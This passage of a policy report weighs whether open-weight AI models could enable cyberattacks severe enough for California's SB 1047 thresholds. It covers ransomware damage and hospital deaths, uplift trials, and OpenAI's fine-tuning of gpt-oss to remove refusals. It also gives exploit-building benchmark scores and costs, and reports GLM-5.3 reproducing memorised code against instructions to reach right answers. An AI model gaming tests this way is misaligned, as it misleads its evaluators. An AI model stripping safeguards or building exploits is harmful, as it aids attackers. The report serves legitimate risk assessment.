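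UnitedHealth lent $9.03 billion to doctors and hospitals that had stopped getting paid, and they had repaid $4.5 billion by the end of the year. The loans show how much cash the attack held up, but any amount repaid does not count as damage.

Official crime statistics, by contrast, understate the damage. The FBI recorded $49.2 million of ransomware losses in 2021, from 3,729 reports. According to GAO, this total excludes lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and the fees of outside specialists, and some victims report no amount. By this count, all the ransomware in the United States in 2021, the year of the Colonial attack, did less than a tenth of the damage that SB 1047 required.

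A reasonable compromise is to count recovery costs and lost business but not customers' losses, since companies have to report the first two to their investors. By that count, NotPetya and the Change Healthcare attack both meet the threshold.

### Deaths

SB 1047 also counted mass casualties as critical harm, and for years the evidence that cyberattacks kill people consisted mostly of individual cases. A lawsuit in Alabama blamed a newborn's death on a ransomware attack, according to Michigan Public (2023). TechSpot's *Ransomware attacks on hospitals impact patients with longer stays* describes a patient in Germany who died while being moved from a hospital that attackers had disabled, though the authorities concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

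The best evidence now comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a database of ransomware attacks to records from Medicare, the US government health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The 2023 draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counts 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. Neprash told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that she got the idea from a ransom negotiator who said nobody could predict where the next attack would happen. If the timing is close to random, hospitals cannot prepare for an attack, and a change in deaths when one starts is probably due to the attack. Neprash also thought the study might find no harm, because much American hospital care does little for patients' health.

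The economists looked at patients who were in a hospital bed when an attack began and compared them with patients whose stay had ended in the weeks before. That comparison is unfair by itself, since people who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have left. So they made the same comparison on the same dates at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state that nobody had attacked, and subtracted:

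$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{during}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{during}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $A$ is the share of patients who died in the attacked hospitals and $C$ is the share who died in the comparison hospitals. Before adjustment for age or illness, the gap in death rates between the two groups of patients was about 4.0 percentage points at the attacked hospitals and 2.8 at the comparison hospitals, so the effect was 1.2 points.

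Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points with the full set of adjustments. When they instead compared attacked hospitals with hospitals that were attacked later, the increase was 1.40 points. The average death rate in the data was about 3.7%, so the risk of dying rose by 34% to 38%.

The finding is fairly solid, but its exact size is uncertain. The margin of error on the first estimate runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. Without the two largest attacks, the estimate falls to 1.15 points and the statistical support is weaker. The 2023 draft had smaller estimates and found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. This may be because some of the patients who died had only weeks to live, or because the extra deaths were too few to show up in a larger and noisier total.

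Neighbouring hospitals take in many of the patients an attacked hospital turns away. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two nearby emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more strokes to treat, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals.

SecureWorld (2024) reported an estimate from a draft of the study that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, less than one per attack. The true number is higher, because the data leave out younger patients and many older ones with private plans, and because the published study found a larger effect than the draft. Even so, these are not mass casualties in the ordinary sense. The total is close to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, but that threshold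 applies to a single incident, and these deaths came from dozens of separate attacks over six years.

A single large enough attack could cross that threshold. At the same rate of deaths per hospital, an attacker would have to disable about 120 to 190 hospitals at once to kill 50 Medicare patients. If the toll among all patients were three times the Medicare toll, disabling 40 to 65 hospitals would be enough to kill 50 people. The largest attack in the study hit 22 hospitals.

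### What the attackers needed

Attackers have caused billions of dollars of damage without AI, so another loss of that size after a model's release would not show that the model caused it. Most cases would depend on what the model contributed, particularly whether the attack would have been significantly harder without it.

That is harder to show for a model whose main skill is finding new flaws, because none of the six attacks is known to have started with a zero-day. The attackers at Colonial and Change Healthcare logged in with passwords, and a second login check might well have stopped them. McGlave and colleagues note that ransomware gangs typically get into hospitals through deceptive emails or known flaws in common software, which hospitals are often slow to patch. A model that could write convincing emails and try stolen passwords at thousands of companies might have helped these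 attackers more than one that could break into a web browser.

EternalBlue is the main evidence on the other side. It was a sophisticated exploit that, as far as anyone knows, only governments had used before the leak. WannaCry and NotPetya followed within three months, even though a patch was already available. This is the closest precedent for what might happen if a developer published a model that could write such exploits. The Russian unit that prosecutors blame for NotPetya had caused blackouts in Ukraine before the leak, so it could do harm without EternalBlue. But Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya spread so easily in large part because of the leaked code, and most of the losses they measured were at companies far from Ukraine.

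## Would the open models of 2024 and 2025 have met the threshold?

Judged on hacking alone, the open models of 2024 and 2025 would not have met SB 1047's threshold. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 405B in July 2024, while the California legislature was still debating the bill, and OpenAI published those of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Both companies tested their models' hacking ability, and neither model came close to writing an exploit like EternalBlue. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so these results don't show what today's models can do.

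### The US government's advice in July 2024

President Biden ordered a review of open weights in October 2023. NTIA published its findings in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions.

NTIA expected open models to help hackers most in the near term with phishing, meaning deceptive messages that trick people into handing over passwords or opening infected files. It also noted that Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, may have helped attackers obtain employees' login details. But it doubted that hackers would always find it worth their time to rebuild their methods around open models.

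NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act, but to hold off on restrictions until the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It proposed measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it, to judge how much warning the government would get. Because a release can't be undone, restrictions work best before an open model catches up. NTIA admitted that the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after a developer had released the model. To partly address this, it proposed testing closed models as an early warning.

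AISI estimated in 2026 that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten the year before, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. SB 1047 took more than six months to go from its March 2024 draft to the governor's veto. A legislature that starts work when a closed model first shows a dangerous skill could easily finish after an open model has it.

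### Meta's trial with 62 employees

NTIA wanted evidence on marginal risk, and Meta had published some a week earlier in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Each spent an hour attacking a practice target on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, without an AI model, then an hour attacking a different target of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3 405B. Wan and colleagues counted the phases each person completed, from mapping the network and finding a flaw to exploiting it and gaining higher privileges.

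With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance variation between people could explain both. One expert considered the model as bad as themselves at these targets. No novice finished a whole challenge, even with help.

The result for novices is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A 22% gain would matter if it were real, but the study could detect only large effects, as Wan and colleagues acknowledged. Detecting an effect half as big takes about four times as many people. The order of the two stages also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have produced some of the gain, while some volunteers were short of time in the second hour. Meta could have controlled for practice by having half the group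 start with the model.

Llama 3 405B did much worse on its own. In 85 test runs against a Windows server with known vulnerabilities, it found open network ports but failed every time it tried to use an exploit. It did beat GPT-4 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by more than 20% at exploiting flaws in very small practice programs. In phishing, the risk that most worried NTIA, a judge model rated GPT-4 Turbo and the open Qwen 2 72B significantly more successful than Llama. The simulated victims were also language models, so the result is a rough guide to how real people would respond, but it suggests that attackers who wanted help with phishing already had better options.

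### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Meta mostly tested Llama without retraining it for hacking, but an attacker who has the weights can retrain them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker knew how to train models and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

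Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it to hack using 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest problems in which the player breaks into a practice system or cracks a code to obtain a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line, security tools and a web browser. They blocked websites with published solutions and kept the professional-level challenges out of training to use as a test.

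The extra training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's most capable closed models at the time.

The other test used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. These are simulated networks in which the model had to carry out an attack in several steps. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. The two OpenAI documents disagree about the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that there were some successes, while the model card reports none. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison but expected that a security professional could solve all five.

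Most of the failures came from the model misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Removing its refusals did not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused a task in these hacking tests. Its safety training would therefore have done little to stop an attacker with similar requests.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the benefit with the formula

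$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

where pass@$k$ is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in $k$ tries, $p$ is the chance of success on one try, and $\alpha$ allows for the model repeating its mistakes. If $\alpha$ is 1, the tries are independent, and a model with a 10% chance on each try needs about 13 to reach 75%. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it needs about 173. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the estimate was 367 tries. An attacker searching a private copy of some open-source code could afford that many, but hundreds of failed break-ins on a live network would probably attract attention.

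The argument for releasing gpt-oss was that OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level for hacking, and that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 even after hostile retraining. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that gpt-oss did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, and OpenAI released the weights.

That conclusion is less well supported for hacking, because Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three rival open models on biology but only with o3 on hacking. OpenAI could monitor how people used o3, so a somewhat weaker model that nobody monitored could still have been more useful to some attackers.

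### The case against trusting the tests

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had argued three months earlier that tests like these underestimate attackers. They let Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, retry tasks, work for longer, rewrite its own instructions and procedures, and train on its own successes. Eight hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, cost $20 at $2.50 an hour and raised the model's score by more than 40% on hacking tasks written for high-school students. Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because the attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked.

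The gain is striking, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss would improve as much. The tasks were much easier than the professional challenges, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools, which left less room for cheap improvements. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise gpt-oss's scores, and none added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they might have missed some of the model's ability. Their training data contained no real zero-days, and their tools were basic. Other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several AI agents. Outside reviewers urged OpenAI to use stronger agent tools in all its tests, but it did so only in some because it expected little benefit in the rest.

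One of the reviewers was METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account before publication, and had not asked METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High", so outsiders could see the scores but not how far they were from that threshold.

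Another critic, De Gregorio (2025), noted in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, scored over 90% on a test of hacking knowledge. The test was multiple choice, however, so it didn't show that the model could break into a network. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argued that even good capability tests are not enough to assess risk, which also depends on whether attackers adopt the models and what they gain by it. They examined models as assistants to hackers and judged the risk moderate.

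De Gregorio's stronger argument was that release is permanent. People will still have gpt-oss in 2030, along with whatever tools exist by then, so a test with the tools of 2025 can't show how dangerous the release will be.

Released weights are permanent, but they matter less as newer models appear. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) estimated that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time at hacking tasks that take an expert six minutes, and that this length was doubling about every five months. At that rate it would reach 24 minutes in ten months. By the time better tools have made an old open model dangerous, most attackers will probably prefer a newer one. Permanence therefore matters most when a model is already close to the threshold at release. Wallace and colleagues also warned that the risk from a series of small releases could add up.

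### What later evidence showed

The critics were right that the tests missed something. In April 2026 AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, gave small open models code in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. It also reports that a model with 5.1 billion active parameters worked out the core of a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. Those sizes match gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, both of which AISLE has used for this kind of analysis, according to its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*.

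But AISLE had made the job much easier. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the models received detailed context, including which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that the models caught the real flaw 18 times out of 18 but also raised false alarms 12 times out of 18. At that rate, a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, would produce about 666 false alarms. An attacker could rule those out by trying to exploit each one, but exploitation is the harder part of the work. In *System Over Model, Tested*, a researcher ran gpt-oss-20b over about 50 FreeBSD files instead of a chosen extract. The model seemed to miss the flaw on the first run, though a rerun made the result less clear.

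Later tests also supported the critics' point about computing budgets. The hacking tasks that the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours in length when researchers let it process five times as much text, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The developers' prediction about harm has held up better than their measurements. Of the six large attacks described earlier, only the one on Jaguar Land Rover came after these releases, and there is no public evidence that it depended on AI. In 2026 Lawfare found that open models, which by then included much stronger ones, were speeding up expert hackers' work but could not run fully automated campaigns on request.

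### The five tests applied

SB 1047 would not have covered gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train it. Under the same rough assumptions about speed and price as for GLM-5.3, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and $5 million, far below both the bill's minimums. The five tests can still show whether either release was dangerous enough to stop.

Almost nothing about the size of the damage or the type of target supported a ban. Neither company estimated how much damage an attack with its model could do, and the hardest of OpenAI's five test networks was an online shop. No test involved the controllers of a power station or a waterworks.

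The models also failed the criterion concerning the model's role. Llama did not carry out an attack in any of 85 runs, and gpt-oss could not get through even an easy network without help. AISLE's later findings don't change this, because pointing to a faulty piece of code probably does not amount to the "precise instructions" that the bill required.

It is less certain what attackers could have done without the models. Meta's trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit to novices, and OpenAI never compared gpt-oss with other open models on hacking. But the threshold is met only if the harm would be significantly more difficult without the model, which implies a large effect. Meta's trial could have detected a large effect and did not find one.

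Nobody published a probability that either model would enable a $500 million attack, but both had failed at practice targets, so there was little reason to think it was more than very small. Withholding the models would certainly have been a loss to everyone who wanted to run or adapt them for ordinary work. Cyber risk alone would not have justified barring either release.

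## How well do today's open models find and exploit software flaws?

The best open models are now much better at hacking than gpt-oss was. When Japan's AI Safety Institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026, the model built complete exploits for seven of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2, released about two months before GLM-5.3, built none. The best closed models are still well ahead of both. Open models' ability to find unknown flaws is harder to judge, because in the most widely quoted tests the model starts with a known flaw.

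### What the tests measure

Suppose someone tells a model that PumpDesk's login page mishandles long names. If the model writes a name that crashes the page, it has triggered a known flaw. This is the easiest job, since the model has been told what to look for and can check at once whether the page has crashed. To find an unknown flaw, the model has to search all of PumpDesk's code with no hint about where a flaw is or whether there is one. To build an exploit, it has to turn the crash into something an attacker can use, such as access to an administrator's account.

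CyberGym measures how well models trigger known flaws. The model gets a program's source code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. Cornelißen notes that this differs from finding a vulnerability.

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well AI models build exploits. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes the test in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test covers 41 flaws, all more recent than 2023, and each is worth up to 16 points. The model earns a few points for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, more for being able to read and change the program's memory at will, and more again for controlling which instruction the program runs next.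 The top result is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the program run any code they like. The overall score is the share of available points that the model earns.

The model has the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. Its task is to work backwards from a published fix to an exploit, like the latecomer in the PumpDesk story.

AISI compared open and closed models on 70 of its "narrow tasks", which cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking codes, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen of the 70 are within reach of a technical person who knows little about security, and eight call for more than ten years' experience. The model gets five attempts at each task. The average score is a decent measure of general hacking skill, but it doesn't separately measure how good a model is at finding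 new flaws.

### GLM-5.3 on CyberGym and ExploitBench

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the best result of any model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 is practically tied with the two closed models at triggering known flaws but trails them by more than 20 points at exploiting them. Its first place on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it is compared with closed models.

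Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. The model also more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, which Z.ai had not set out to do. It got better at building exploits because training rewarded it for building them. A developer can apparently produce a model that is good at writing exploits while aiming for a more defensive skill.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 from Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, the gap of six could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about ten.

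GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of those attempts and scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only exploits that worked, while ExploitBench also gives points for partial progress. In the Japanese results, GLM-5.3 won about 342 of the 656 points available, including 112 for its seven complete exploits. The rest, about two-thirds of its points, came from exploits that stopped short of arbitrary code execution.

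The comparisons also use different closed models. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 can be nearly level with Mythos Preview and still be 24 points behind Mythos 5.

### What government testers found

Fasano and colleagues report that an assessment CAISI published on September 17 ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model for hacking. The model scored about 9.8 out of 16 points (61%) on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article about the October test. CAISI gave the model three attempts at each flaw and kept the best, which helps explain why its figure is higher than Z.ai's.

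Japan's AI Safety Institute published a first study on October 2 that compared GLM-5.2 with two closed Claude models. It concluded that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open models only to a limited extent. The institute then repeated the test with GLM-5.3, mostly with one attempt per flaw and at most 300 exchanges between the model and its tools. On October 30 it reported average scores of 8.34 out of 16 for GLM-5.3, 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 reached at least the middle of the test's five levels on 31 flaws, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8 and five for GLM-5.2. Graders ran the submitted code to see what it did, so a plausible description of an attack would not have earned points.

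The table shows ExploitBench scores as percentages of the available points. A dash marks a pairing for which no score appears in these sources.

| Model | Z.ai's tests | CAISI's tests | Japanese institute's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24.4% | 21.4% and 24% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32.2% | 32% (with AISI) | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | — | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | — | 40.7% | — |
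| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54.4% | About 61%, best of three | 52.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | — | 57.2% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 76.5% | — | — |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | 78.0% | — | — |

The testers used different settings, so a gap of a few points between columns means little. But all three ranked the open models in the same order and found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

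### Kimi K3's failure to finish an exploit

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the main evidence that open models are less dangerous than people fear. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested it together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

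Kimi K3 finished none of the 41 tasks but scored 32% because it often got part of the way. The zero is more informative than the 32%, because an exploit that only crashes the browser is close to useless to an attacker who wants to take over a computer. The zero doesn't prove that Kimi K3 can never finish an exploit, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. The institutes also ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

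*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited the Kimi K3 result as a sign that open models might be less dangerous than feared. That was a fair reading in August, when the only hacking scores available for GLM-5.3 were Z.ai's own, but the Japanese results have since superseded it. A model with GLM-5.3's success rate of seven in 41 would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring zero. The Japanese institute's conclusion about limited spread, which rested on GLM-5.2, was out of date within four weeks. Because a new open model can change the evidence this quickly, a reassuring test of the previous model is a poor basis for a decision about the next.

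### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

Z.ai has the most impressive figures on new flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, including operating systems, browser engines and network protocols. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old.

The number of serious flaws is less clear. SC Media reports that 1,097 were of medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. Axios also credits Z.ai's GLM models as a group, so GLM-5.3 may not have found all the flaws. Some were in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, whose maintainers can check Z.ai's reports.

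Counts of suspected flaws can shrink a great deal once people examine them. Cornelißen cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which models produced 759 crashes. Researchers sorted through these by hand and confirmed nine zero-days, or one for every 84 crashes. The paper tested earlier models, and Z.ai may have checked its findings before counting them, so that ratio can't simply be applied to the 2,436.

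Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking skills of AI models, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The original code was in the model's training data, so the model could detect changes by comparing the altered version with what it had memorised. In some runs this gave it an early clue, and in others it only confirmed a flaw the model had already identified as possible.

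Memory is much less useful for finding real zero-days. When a flaw has been in PumpDesk since its first release, there is no correct version to remember. Irregular's test may therefore have made GLM-5.3 look better at finding new flaws than it is. (Memory could help against a utility that runs an old version of a program, if the model had seen the corrected one in training.) Irregular has seen closed models draw on memory too.

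There is some independent evidence that GLM-5.3 can find new flaws. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe attacks on Firefox in which the model combined a flaw that had a public fix with one that nobody had published. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, patched the second flaw after the researchers reported it. The evidence covers only one new flaw in one program, but these attacks are much closer to what an attacker would do than the tasks in CyberGym are.

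### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI reached its estimate of four to seven months by matching open models with closed models that did about as well on the same tasks, then counting the months between their releases. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched a closed model from five months earlier. The figure of seven months comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

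The same method gave a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what open models can do because it did not tune its set-up for them.

CAISI combines the results of several tests into one score, using a method based on item response theory. Exam boards use this kind of method to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that most others fail. On CAISI's scale, a gain of $\Delta$ points changes the odds of solving a task like this:

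$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 10^{\Delta/400}$$

A model that solves a task 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher has ten times those odds, or 10 to 4, so it solves the task about 71% of the time. By this measure, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which also implies a lag of four months.

Combining tests is sensible because the models' ranking depends on the test. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by about five points on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges. GLM-5.2 scored well below both models on both tests.

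Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates models' hacking ability with its Cyber ECI, an index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the newer GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open model, matching the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

This doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since AISI's study, because Epoch AI used a different mix of tests. A lag of six to seven months means GLM-5.3 matches closed models from January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, so an open model that had made up most but not all of that jump would still match only the closed models from before April, and its lag would look long. The lag is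 probably shorter on exploit building alone. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench scores in the three sets of tests range from 52% to 61%, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's, which puts the lag between four and five months.

In July, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 largely repeated them on ExploitBench in August. The best closed models had improved further by then, and OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on the benchmark in September.

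These lags compare models' abilities, not attackers' access to them. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards off to measure the most they could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Open models restrict their users much less, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. For an attacker whom Anthropic and OpenAI would turn away, GLM-5.3 may have been the best model available for writing exploits in the autumn of 2026, even though it was months behind the frontier.

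### What each task costs

Open models are also cheaper to use. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference was much larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Tasks that a model solves every time are relatively easy for it, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of hard exploits. The Japanese institute's figures are a better guide. According to 日本時事新聞, running GLM-5.3 on all 41 V8 flaws cost an estimated $679.28, or $16.57 per flaw, and took about 74 hours. Seven attempts ended in arbitrary code execution, so each complete exploit cost about $97 on average, counting the failed attempts.

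On the 40 flaws where the institute could compare all three models, GLM-5.3 used the most tokens to reach the lowest level of the test, an average of 11.3 million. Reaching that level still cost only $3.70, against $7.26 for Claude Opus 4.8, because Z.ai charges much less per token.

Even a small criminal gang could afford exploits at about $100 each. But it would still need a flaw to start from and a way to check its results, both of which ExploitBench supplies.

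### How far to trust the scores

Z.ai had an interest in a high score because it sells access to GLM-5.3 and presented the model as a tool for defenders. A developer can test its own model under the most favourable settings and its rivals under worse ones. This is mostly no longer a concern for the ExploitBench results, because government testers in two countries got similar results for GLM-5.3. No government tester has done a comparable check of the CyberGym score or the 2,436 flaws.

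Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it sells closed models and benefits if customers and lawmakers come to see open ones as dangerous. Fasano and colleagues say that the safeguards on GLM-5.3 are weak and that Claude's held up against the same attacks, a result one would expect Anthropic to publicise. But the count of working exploits is less convenient for the company, since it puts a cheap open model almost level with the one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The count is also consistent with CAISI's and Japan's results.

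Cheating is more worrying, because it can mislead an honest tester. In a separate set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach the right answer. A tester who looked only at the answers would have missed this. ExploitBench has a milder version of the problem, because its flaws are public and a model may have seen analyses of them, or even finished exploits, during training. The Japanese institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its exploits or partly remembered them. That uncertainty makes it much harder to predict what the model could do with a new flaw, though it hardly matters to an attacker who wants to use the old ones.

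Tests can also underestimate a model. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, far below GLM-5.2. The testers read the logs and found that the model had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws. After they changed three settings for how the software handled the model's reasoning, the score rose to 8.34. An attacker can experiment with settings too, so a low score is weak evidence that an open model is safe.

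Even an accurate ExploitBench score is weak evidence of whether a model can break into a real computer. The test runs V8 on its own, while Chrome runs it inside a sandbox, which keeps code in a web page away from the rest of the machine. An attacker who takes over V8 must still escape the sandbox. Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on computing to attack Chrome with GLM-5.3 and failed, although they caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

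The V8 exploits change the answer on one of the five tests, the model's role, because gpt-oss produced nothing like them when OpenAI tested it. But each exploit covers only one step of an attack.

A stronger open model may already be available. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, and Ament and colleagues wrote that the company's early benchmark results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

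## Can open models carry out a whole attack on critical infrastructure?

Open models can sometimes carry out a whole attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. A real power company or hospital is usually a harder target. The three best-documented real intrusions in which AI did much of the work all involved closed models, and none shut down a utility or a hospital.

### From entry to lasting disruption

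Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an attack on a company's network into seven stages. The attacker gathers information about the target, gets into one machine and secures a way to stay there. The attacker then steals login details, gains higher privileges and spreads to other machines. The last stage is usually taking control of the system that manages accounts across the network.

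An attacker who wants to shut down a hospital has nearly finished at that point. Doctors can't work normally if the attacker locks the computers that hold patient records. How long the disruption lasts depends largely on how fast the hospital can rebuild those computers. The attack on Change Healthcare cost more than $3 billion, and the attackers didn't operate any physical machinery.

Causing a blackout or cutting off a water supply takes more work. If the stranger from the PumpDesk story controlled every office computer at the water utility, the pumps would still be running. The stranger would have to find a way from the office network to the operational technology, work out which controller does what, and cause a problem that the engineers couldn't fix quickly. The attackers who cut Ukraine's power in 2015 managed all of this, except that engineers restored the power within about six hours.

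Long attacks are fragile because one failed stage can end them. If an attack has $n$ stages, and a model gets through each with probability $p$ regardless of how the others went, its chance of completing the attack is

$$p^{n}$$

A model that succeeds at each stage of a seven-stage attack 80% of the time will complete only 21% of its attacks (0.8⁷). Retrying failed stages can raise that rate, but on a monitored network the first failure may alert the defenders, so the 21% estimate is more accurate there.

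### Results on simulated networks

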